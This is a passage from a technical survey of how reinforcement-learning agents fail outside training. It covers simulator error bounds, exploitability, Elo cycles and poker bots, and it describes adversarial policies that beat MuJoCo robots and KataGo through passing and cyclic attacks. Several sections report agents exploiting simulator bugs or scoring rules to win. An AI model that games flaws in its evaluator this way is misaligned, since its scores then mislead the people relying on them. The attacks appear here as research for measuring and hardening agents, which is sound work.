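The reverse construction isn't always possible. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and one reward function rewards pressing the left button while another rewards pressing the right. The two functions rank the policies "always press left" and "always press right" in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But neither policy's score depends on what the machine does next, so no change to the transition model can alter their order, and no flawed simulator could produce the same reversal.

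#### Comparing a few finished agents

The inversion theorem doesn't apply when a tester compares six finished agents, because a finite set of policies contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and almost any finite set of policies, there is a different, nontrivial reward function that never reverses the original ranking.

Their proof uses the fact that any list of numbers is a valid reward function. It starts with a reward that ranks policy A above B and B above C, then gradually changes it into its negative, which reverses the ranking. At some point two policies must tie. If A and B tie first, the reward at that point still ranks both above C, so it has lost one distinction without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original theorem omitted, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one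 line. If they do, all the policies tie at the same moment and the new reward is trivial.

This doesn't work for transition models, because probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a model has no "negative" to move towards. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample with two states, each with one action that scores a point. One policy always takes the scoring action, another takes it in only one of the states, and a third never takes it. The policies rank in that order under every transition model. All models are therefore equivalent, so the task has no pair of models that is both unexploitable and non-equivalent.

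This counterexample disproves the general guarantee, but it is harmless because no simulator error could mislead anyone about those three policies. It does not show that short lists of agents are always at risk. The paper does not establish which conditions would provide a guarantee for models.

### How much error a simulator can afford

The size of a reversal matters more in practice than its existence. The main tool for bounding it is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far a policy's value in a simulator can differ from its value in reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let both models use the same reward. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the models place on different next states, over all states and actions (its technical name is total variation distance). Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the original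 lemma limits the difference in value to

h(h − 1)δ

The square of the horizon appears because an error at one step affects all the steps after it. This bound is loose, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out. It lets the simulator misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced everything there is. They track the share that the two models still have in common and get a limit that no one can improve:

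B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With h = 100 and δ = 0.05, the old formula allows an error of up to 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. The new formula lowers that limit to 83.

Unlike the inversion theorem, the lemma also limits how much can be lost by training in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that if training finds the best possible policy in the simulator, that policy's value in reality is at most 2B below the best real policy's. Similarly, if one agent's value in the simulator exceeds another's by more than 2B, its value must also be higher in reality. A tester comparing a few finished agents can rely on this guarantee, which the theory of exact rankings can't provide.

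#### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the tighter limit into a rule for planning. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each model prefers its favourite by more than ε. For that to happen, the two models' values must differ by more than 2ε when added over the pair. Each policy contributes at most B, so there is no such reversal as long as B is no greater than ε. Solving for the horizon gives

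H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, δ is the model error defined above, and H is the safe horizon. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, no pair of policies can produce a reversal larger than ε.

If the tolerance ε is 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps. A discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, which requires δ to be about 0.0001. A tolerance of 1 point is 9% of the maximum total at 11 steps but only 1% at 100, so the last column of this table keeps the tolerance at a tenth of the maximum total instead.

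| Effective horizon | Largest δ if ε = 1 | Largest δ if ε is 10% of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 100 steps | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.000001 | 0.00011 |

In a simple worst case, an aircraft earns 1 point for each step it stays in the air. In the simulator, turning left is safe and turning right has a 1% chance of a crash at each step, but in reality the risks are swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, always turning left is worth 11 points in the simulator and 10 in reality, while always turning right is worth 10 in the simulator and 11 in reality. At a horizon of 100, the same error makes these values 100 and about 50 instead of 11 and 10.

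Ordinary errors do less damage than the limit allows. The 2026 paper computes actual reversals for pairs of models with three states, an effective horizon of 10 and policies with one adjustable probability. One pair, with δ = 0.81, produced a largest reversal of 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. Another had a smaller error, δ = 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35 against a limit of 8.52. The size of an error was a poor guide to the harm because its location also matters. *World Models* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that a model that predicts well isn't necessarily the most useful one for training a policy.

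#### From values to win rates

These limits assume a reward at every step, whereas a game pays for a win only once. A step in Lobel and Parr's proof can be adapted to win rates. After t steps, the probabilities that the two models assign to the possible states still overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. If the state records who has won, one policy's win rate in a game of N steps can differ between the models by at most

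1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ

For δ = 0.0001, this is about 1 percentage point over 100 steps. An AlphaDogfight match could last 300 seconds at 50 steps a second, or 15,000 steps, and the same error per step then allows a difference of 78 points. This is again a worst case, in which every error favours the same side, but it shows that a simulator can be nearly right at each step and still give a very inaccurate win rate for a long game.

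Even this limit is usually unavailable for a flight simulator, because the definition of δ treats next states as either the same or different. If a simulator without randomness puts an aircraft one millimetre from where it should be, δ is 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. The inversion theorem also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, but an aircraft's position and speed vary continuously.

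*On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a limit that does account for distance, for models without randomness. The limit applies only if γL(1 + K) is less than 1, where L measures how much a small difference in state or action can grow in one step and K measures how sharply the policy's actions respond to the state. If γ = 0.99 and differences neither grow nor shrink by themselves (L = 1), K must be below about 0.01, so the policy can hardly react to changes in the state. Dogfights probably don't meet this condition, since Lockheed's team found tiny rounding differences that could grow enough to change the winner.

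#### Errors that training seeks out

The limits so far use the worst error anywhere in the model. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma that weights each error by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action in the simulator. A bug that the policy never encounters adds nothing to this weighted error. But if a bug yields high reward, each round of training sends the agent there more often, and the weighted error rises even though the simulator hasn't changed. Checking the simulator's accuracy along the paths of an early policy can therefore miss the errors that matter to the final one.

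For simulators learned from data, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the possible error also grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, exploitation in practice is concentrated where the model is most uncertain because it had little training data. Developers can estimate that uncertainty, for example by training several models and checking where their predictions differ. This helps less with a hand-written simulator, because the programmer may have been certain of a rule that was wrong.

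### A new opponent as a new simulator

The theory has so far left out the opponent, but a standard construction can bring it in. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the agent's action a and the opponent's action b. If the opponent follows a fixed rule o(b|s), which gives the probability of each action in the current state, one can average over its actions:

T_o(s′|s, a) = Σ_b o(b|s) · T(s′|s, a, b)

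The result is an ordinary transition model with the opponent built in. If the state records hits, health and the winner, the reward function doesn't need a separate term for the opponent. Replacing the opponent then changes only the transition model, just as changing the physics would.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* doesn't apply its theorem to opponents, but the theorem holds for them too. Unless policies rank the same against two fixed opponents, or all do equally well against one of them, some policy is better than another against the first opponent and worse against the second. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is better than always playing scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, but worse against one who always plays scissors. Overfitting to an opponent is in this sense a form of model exploitation, even if the simulator's physics is perfect.

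Changing the opponent can also change the model a great deal. Suppose a table-tennis opponent steps left 60% of the time in training and 50% of the time in a match. The difference between the two models, δ, can then be as large as 0.1, which for ε = 1 gives a safe horizon of about 4 steps. If one opponent always steps left and the other always steps right, δ can reach 1. Few bugs in a physics engine would alter so many transitions by so much. Such large changes help explain why the StarCraft policies that Deng and colleagues tested did so badly against new scripts.

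#### When the opponent reacts

The construction assumes that the opponent chooses its actions from the current state alone. An opponent that remembers earlier moves may respond differently in the same state, so no single probability o(b|s) describes it. One can add the whole history of the game to the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the game's length.

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that learning can be very slow against an opponent whose fixed rule depends on the history. In the small game they construct, a learner that sees only the opponent's actions may need twice as many games for each step added to the game before it can match the best simple policy. For a game of 20 steps, that is on the order of a million games. Nearly the same holds for an opponent without memory that picks one of several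 fixed rules at random before each game. The learner can't average those rules into one transition model, because the opponent keeps the same rule throughout a game. These are worst cases, and an ordinary opponent may be much easier to learn.

If an adaptive opponent studies the agent between games and changes its rule in response, the transition model depends on the agent's own policy. Two policies then can't be compared under a single model, because each would face a different opponent. The Lucas critique describes a similar problem in economics, where a policy based on a model of how people behave may fail once people adapt to the policy. Banger adapted on a small scale when he changed his tactics before the fifth fight, so Falco's results in the first four fights measured its value against his earlier tactics.

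The averaging works again for an opponent facing a frozen agent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) builds the frozen agent into the transition model, so the opponent faces an ordinary MDP. Finding the best response to the agent is then a standard reinforcement-learning problem, and an opponent can train on it for as long as the agent stays the same.

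## Theory and measurement: how far a winning agent can be beaten

A win rate is an average over the opponents the testers chose. Game theory instead uses the agent's result against the opponent best able to beat it. Researchers have measured or estimated this result for several programs that looked strong in ordinary matches, and some were very easy to beat.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

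The definitions apply to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Let v(π, σ) be the average result of policy π against opponent σ. The best response to π is the opponent that makes v(π, σ) as low as possible. The value of the game, v*, is the highest average that any policy can guarantee against every opponent. The exploitability of π is the difference:

e(π) = v* − min_σ v(π, σ)

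A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In these games, a policy belongs to an equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is zero. Such a policy may still lose single games through bad luck, but no opponent can push its average result below v*.

Many games treat the two players differently, for example by letting one move first. For these games, researchers average how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, as defined in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One side's value is minus the other's, so the game values cancel out of this average. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, researchers can therefore compute it without solving the game. Most of the computation goes into the best responses, because finding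 them exactly means going through the whole tree of possible games.

### An agent that wins 80% of its rounds

In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose an agent trains against a pool of opponents that plays rock 80% of the time, paper 10% and scissors 10%. If the agent always plays paper, it averages

0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.7

a round. No policy does better against this pool, so more training would not change the agent. But an opponent that notices the habit will switch to scissors and win every round. The value of the game is 0, so the agent's exploitability is 1, the maximum.

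| Policy | Average against the pool | Average against its best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.7 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper half the time, otherwise a random move | +0.35 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A random move every round | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random player is safe, but it wins no more often than it loses, even against opponents who play rock almost every time. Someone who knew that the pool of opponents would never change could reasonably prefer the agent that always plays paper. That agent's win rate is misleading only if the opponents can change.

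Exploitability also doesn't measure how long an opponent needs to find the weakness. Anyone would notice within a few rounds that an opponent always plays paper, but finding a flaw in a large neural network may take a lot of searching. Programs can also learn to adapt quickly. In *L2E*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a program to exploit unfamiliar opponents after a few interactions, and it did so in two poker games and a simple soccer game.

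### A glitch that no simulated opponent can punish

Now suppose a bug makes the simulator accept a fourth move, "glitch", which beats rock, paper and scissors and draws with itself. In the real game, glitch loses to all three.

An agent that always plays glitch wins every round against the original pool. An adaptive opponent in the simulator can't beat it, because the best reply is to also play glitch and draw. The agent's exploitability in the simulator is therefore zero, and "always glitch" is the only equilibrium policy there. In reality, the agent loses every round to anyone who plays an ordinary move, so its real exploitability is 1.

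Adaptive opponents make this problem worse because they learn the glitch too, and then any agent that plays a move without it loses to them. Training against such opponents would have corrected an agent that always plays paper, but here it pushes the agent to keep using the exploit.

An equilibrium policy can also include a glitch that has a counter. Suppose that in the simulator the glitch beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. The only equilibrium policy then plays rock, scissors and glitch each a third of the time. If the glitch loses to everything in the real game, a real opponent can always play rock against this policy, drawing a third of the rounds and winning the rest.

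Training against adaptive opponents in a flawed simulator can therefore correct opponent overfitting but not simulator exploits. Heron's training league for the AlphaDogfight Trials probably had this limit. If all 102 agents in the league used the contest's gun, which didn't require aiming ahead of a moving target, Falco couldn't have learned from any of them that real bullets take time to arrive.

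### Cycles, and why a rating hides them

A game with a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive. Elo ratings, which chess and Go players use widely, leave no room for such a cycle. Elo predicts that A beats B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

where r_A and r_B are the two ratings. Under this formula, odds multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 4-to-1 favourite over C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proves that Elo can reproduce a set of win rates only if the odds multiply in this way for every three players.

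It also points out that adding copies of a player to a pool can inflate the rating of anyone who beats that player. In a tournament of eight agents that always play rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, paper beats eight of its nine opponents and gets the top rating, while scissors gets the lowest. If a draw counts as half a win, the fitted ratings give paper about a 98% chance of beating scissors, although scissors always wins.

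Cycles also occur between serious programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* takes published results for eight Go programs and examines three closely: a version of AlphaGo that used a value network, another that used a policy network, and an older program, Zen.

| Match | Observed win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
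| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while a system that adds two numbers per program to represent cycles gives the right one in all three.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any game in which both players have the same options splits into two parts. In the transitive part, each result is the difference between two ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. In a purely transitive game, the choice of training opponent wouldn't matter, because the same policy would be best against all of them.

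The cyclic part is a problem for self-play. An agent that starts with rock learns paper to beat itself, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, so the agent appears to improve steadily when it is only repeating the same three strategies. A tester who had seen only rock and paper would make a similar mistake and conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

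They compared training methods in two games chosen for being highly non-transitive. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. In both games, the final self-play agent did worse than populations of agents trained against mixtures of earlier agents. Part of the gap came from comparing one agent with many. When they kept all the agents self-play had produced, self-play still came last in the other game, but in Blotto it slightly beat two of the three alternatives.

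#### How common cycles are

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that the strategies of real games form the shape of a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents the cycles among strategies of similar strength. A top is widest in the middle, so cycles should be most common among middling players and rarer among the strongest. The paper reports this shape in nine games and proves that long cycles exist in a class of games that includes chess, Go and StarCraft II. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess, whether it measured strength by Elo or by win rate.

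If this picture is right, beating a pool of average opponents is weak evidence that an agent will beat other average opponents, but the agent can escape many cycles by getting stronger. That is somewhat reassuring about very strong agents. However, researchers can only estimate the spinning top's shape from the strategies they have sampled, so their estimate may miss an unusual strategy that beats a strong agent but loses to nearly all others.

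Elo can also fail without cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are transitive but not additive, meaning that the better player usually wins, but the odds don't match the differences between ratings. In the earlier example, A might beat C at odds of 50 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Elo would get the odds wrong but still rank the players correctly. The paper acknowledges that people have observed cycles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II.

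### Partners from separate training runs

An easy test for overfitting is to repeat the whole training process and then swap partners between runs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called their version joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents in several runs that differed only in the random seed, then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and averaged the two players' combined reward over 100 episodes. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average for partners that trained together and O is the average for partners from separate runs.

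| Task | Trained together (D) | Separate runs (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Laser tag, map with the largest loss | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Collecting apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% |

The separately trained partners had used the same algorithm, map and rewards, so the losses in laser tag show how closely each agent had adapted to the partner it trained with. These losses grew as the maps became larger and the agents could see less of the map. The apple and destination tasks didn't require coordination, and Lanctot and colleagues think this is why agents lost almost nothing in them. When they trained agents against mixtures of policies instead of a single partner, the losses in laser tag fell to between 6% and 15%.

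These figures are based on points rather than win rates. An agent in laser tag scores a point for tagging the other player but loses nothing for being tagged, so a lower total means fewer successful tags overall and doesn't show which agent would win. The test also can't detect a flaw that agents from separate runs would all learn, such as the glitch.

#### A collapse that self-play did not show

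*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), a small study, gives a simple example of a misleading self-play record. In this game, two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid, painting the squares they enter. They can also lock a square to stop the opponent repainting it, and whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two agents against each other, then tested one of them against a player that moved at random.

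After 8,000 episodes, the agent beat the random player 73.5% of the time. After 12,000, it won only 21.6% of these games, far fewer than a second random player would have won. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout. The decline would have been hard to detect from that rate, since two agents that improve or deteriorate together will each keep winning about half their games.

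In another run, Singh did not scale the network's inputs to a common range. By episode 8,400, the agent had won 97% to 100% of its recent games against its partner, but it later won only 12.6% against the random player, so its near-perfect win rate was not evidence of general skill.

Singh then replaced one agent with the random player in 20% of training episodes. After 12,000 episodes, the other agent's win rate against the random player averaged 77.1% over ten runs with different seeds. The win rate ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points.

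The study covers only one toy game and has a single author, a high-school student working on a personal computer. The experiments that removed one component at a time used a single run each, and the collapse apparently also comes from a single run. Win rate against a random player is a weak measure, because such a player is very easy to beat. Singh also mixed the same random player into training, so the recovery to 77.1% shows that agents can learn to beat an opponent they have practised against, but not that they would beat an unfamiliar one. The collapse is more informative than the recovery, because an agent that loses to random moves has clearly not learned the game.

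Failures like these don't make self-play a poor method in general. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) computed exact exploitability for five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Researchers had developed specialised methods because they believed that plain self-play fails in such games, but these methods did not outperform generic reinforcement-learning algorithms. Developers therefore can't assume that a more elaborate training scheme has made their agent harder to exploit. The study only compares methods, though, so an agent from the better method may still be easy to exploit.

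### Poker programs that looked equally strong

Poker researchers have long measured exploitability, and their results include a real counterpart to the glitch. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points because players may bet almost any amount. The best programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During a match, the program mapped each situation to the nearest one in the simplified game and played the move it had computed there.

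In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested no-limit poker programs with an opponent called local best response. This opponent can look up the probability that the program would make each move with each possible hand. After every move, it uses these probabilities and Bayes' rule to update the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 two-card hands. It then calculates the expected winnings from several bets, assuming that neither side will raise again, and chooses the bet with the highest.

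Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two forced bets. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, fewer than 24 of these units separated the top three programs in matches against one another. A player that always folds loses 750. Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three, Slumbot and Act1, along with older competition programs called Hyperborean and a program that did not group its cards. This table shows how much local best response won when it only called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

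| Program | Fold, call, bet the pot or go all in | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program without card grouping | −536 | 2,403 |

With 97.5% confidence, the exploitability of each of the four competition programs was above 3,180. Each would have lost less than a quarter as much to its worst-case opponent if it had folded every hand. The programs' close results against one another did not show how exploitable they were. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, although Act1 proved harder to exploit.

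A human opponent would win far less than this, at least at first, because people can't query a program for its exact probabilities. The figures measure how large the weakness is, not how likely an opponent is to find it.

According to Lisý and Bowling, recent competition programs had generally come close to equilibrium in their simplified games. Local best response still won more than 4,700 from both Hyperborean programs using only bet sizes that those simplified games included, so the losses came from the way the programs grouped their cards. A better opponent inside the simplified game couldn't have exposed this mistake, because the hands that the programs confused were identical there. Unlike the glitch player, which had found a bug to exploit, the poker programs had missed distinctions that matter in the real game.

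### Why a failed search proves little

An agent's exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, but a tester can try only some opponents, so testing gives a lower bound on exploitability. If an opponent beats the agent, the agent is exploitable by at least the winning margin, apart from sampling error. If the opponent loses, a better one may still exist.

The program without card grouping shows how far off this bound can be. It had only four options: fold, call, bet the pot and go all in. When limited to the same four, local best response lost 536 units a hand, although an exact best response with that limit would have won 90. A tester who stopped there might have called the program unbeatable, but local best response won 2,403 units a hand when it used other bet sizes.

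The amount won also depends on how the searcher plays. Local best response is greedy and tends to bet too early, before it has much information about the other player's hand. Against the same program, Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 with all 56 bet sizes available from the start and 5,062 when it had to wait until the third round to bet.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker rules in this search with a neural network that learns to beat one frozen agent, so that the method also works in other games. Other experimenters have trained adversaries of this kind against simulated robots and Go programs. In tests on two simple hold'em players, neither the learned search nor the older one, local best response, did better against both. Against a player that moved at random, an exact best response would gain 8.80 big blinds a game, summed over the two seats. The learned search gained 8.71 and local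 best response gained 5.69. Against a player that always called, an exact best response would gain 2.33. The learned search gained 1.61 and local best response gained 2.31.

An agent's losses to a nearly perfect opponent can understate how badly it can be beaten. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, and it lost 0.72 chips a game to an almost exact equilibrium policy. The game is small enough to calculate a best response exactly, and that response would have won about 2.4 chips a game. This made the trained agent slightly more exploitable than a player that moved at random. An equilibrium policy limits how much any opponent can win from it, but it isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a random player only draws on average with someone who always plays rock.

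#### Chess, Go and the scoring rule

In games without hidden information, exploitability is of little use because it can give strong and weak agents the same score. A strong chess program that loses to one clever sequence of moves is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since each loses every game to its best response. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

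Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, and then trained another network to find ways to beat it. In chess, this network beat a copy of AlphaZero saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against copies saved after 100,000 or more. The later copies may have had fewer weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues suggest instead that the network had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against those copies.

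In Go, the search learned to reliably beat a much stronger agent. The agent's network won every game against two established Go programs, even without looking ahead. Giving the agent more time to look ahead only delayed the search's success.

However, the winning tactic relied on how the computer scored the game. The searching player did not pass until the board was almost full. Then both players passed, and the program gave the searching player the win. Human players would have removed the dead stones, which could not have avoided capture, and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero. AlphaZero did have a flaw under the rules it had trained on, since its estimated chance of winning stayed high until the end. But the search won through a simulator exploit, so its success is weak evidence of how AlphaZero would do against a person.

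## Experiments that train an opponent against a fixed agent

Timbers and colleagues searched for ways to beat AlphaZero by keeping it frozen and training an opponent against it. Other researchers have used the same design on simulated robots and on the strongest public Go program. They call the frozen agent the victim and the new opponent the adversary.

An adversary that beats the victim may be a better player in general, or it may have found one weakness and be a poor player otherwise. If it loses matches against other opponents whom the victim would easily beat, it has found a weakness. The amount of training is also evidence. Repeating the victim's whole training would produce an equally strong player, which would win about half its games against the victim. An adversary that wins most games after a few per cent of that training is unlikely to be winning because it is a better player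 in general.

### An opponent that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues used four two-player games in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a human-shaped runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick against another. The other two are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Bansal and colleagues had already trained the victims against old versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victims had received, and rewarded it only for the result of the game.

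In You Shall Not Pass, the best adversary won 86% of 1,000 games as the blocker, while a normal blocker won 47%. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and stayed down instead of blocking, and the runner usually fell over although nothing had touched it.

Any strange behaviour might have had this effect, since the runner had trained only against opponents that ran, kicked and blocked. Gleave and colleagues tested this with an opponent that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the victims there. In Kick and Defend, the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games in some matchups. A goalkeeper can win that game because the kicker misses, so an adversary's wins in Kick and Defend are weaker evidence.

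### Hiding the adversary from its victim

The most informative test in the study is masking, in which Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The opponent kept the same policy, and its body stayed in the simulator, where the runner could still trip over it.

| Runner | Games won by the normal blocker | Games won by the adversary |
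|---|---|---|
| Receives the opponent's position | 47% | 86% |
| Opponent's position masked | 78% | about 1% |

Without the information, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, as one would expect, but it went from losing most games against the adversary to winning nearly all of them.

This is strong evidence about what caused the adversary's wins, because only the victim's input changed. If the adversary had won by getting in the way, hiding it would not have helped the runner, so its wins must have depended on how the runner's policy reacted to its position. Masking also shows that the runner could physically get past a body on the ground and failed only when it had accurate information about that body.

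Masking doesn't identify which feature of the adversary's position made the runner lose. It also replaced the adversary's real position with a false one, so the runner acted as if a normal blocker were still standing in its starting position. Masking would be a poor defence, since a masked runner loses 78% of its games to a normal blocker.

The adversaries did less well in games where they couldn't lie down without losing. In humanoid sumo a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won. Gleave and colleagues also counted it as a loss if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Bansal's team had counted this as a draw, so some of the adversary's wins might have been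 draws under the original rule.

The adversary did even worse in the ant version. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an adversary can do less harm when it controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 for the ant's joints, 24 for the humanoid's). Two body types are too few to establish this explanation, because a four-legged robot may also be harder to knock over.

Gleave and colleagues then tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from nearly nine games in ten to about one in ten. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. When the training mixed both opponents, the normal blocker's win rate rose by only about nine points, to 57%. But when they froze the improved runners and trained new adversaries, these won at least as often as the old one had, by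 lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The extra training seems to have removed the runner's odd reaction to a distant body but left it vulnerable to tripping.

### KataGo and the passing attack

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so better players might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, above about 128 visits, better than any human. These estimates chain together Elo ratings from several programs, so they assume that strength is transitive.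 ELF OpenGo, a program weaker than KataGo, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, which is more direct evidence of KataGo's strength.

The adversary started from a randomly initialized network. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network on any position and used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it learned to win.

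The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took about 20 days on one graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner of the board and left stones scattered through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The games were scored under a version of the Tromp-Taylor computer rules, which gave KataGo no points for an area that still contained enemy stones unless it had already made that area completely safe. The adversary's corner counted in full, so it won. Human players would normally have removed the scattered stones before counting.

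KataGo lost under computer rules that it had trained on at least as often as any others, and its network receives the current rules as an input. One objection is that its opponent's win is an artefact of those rules, since KataGo had already won by human rules. Wang and colleagues report that some observers suspected it had passed early because it had learned to play as people do, or because of its settings. They reply that they had switched off every human-like option.

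The reply establishes that KataGo had a real flaw, but the flaw would not hurt it against a person who scores the board in the usual way. For anyone interested in Go as people play it, the passing attack is a simulator exploit, much like the one Timbers and colleagues found. The attack also weakened when KataGo used a little search. With KataGo at 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games, although a version that used much more compute to simulate KataGo's search exactly still won 88%.

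### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next removed the exploit by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when its remaining moves all lay inside territory it could not lose. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, so the patch barely affected KataGo's normal play. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

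This adversary gets KataGo to build a closed ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

| KataGo's search per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
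|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | no | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits in all these games. More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The last two figures come from 50 games each, and a 72% win rate in 50 games is consistent with a true rate of about 58% to 84%. KataGo was searching far more in these games than it needs to beat any human, so even a 58% win rate against it would be remarkable.

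Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it hadn't become a great Go player. Its training used 14% as much compute as KataGo's, which was far more than the passing adversary's training used.

People could also use the cyclic attack. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The same method beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each, and other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

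### A rules exploit and a strategic weakness

Against KataGo without search, the passing attack won 99.9% of games and the cyclic attack won 100%. These win rates didn't show which attack would matter outside the computer, and the difference appeared only when the researchers changed the conditions.

The passing attack stopped working once KataGo was patched to keep playing, but the cyclic attack worked with and without the patch. The cyclic attack wins by capturing stones, which come off the board under any scoring rules, and people have used it to beat programs from several developers. It therefore exploits a weakness in KataGo's strategy that other Go programs share.

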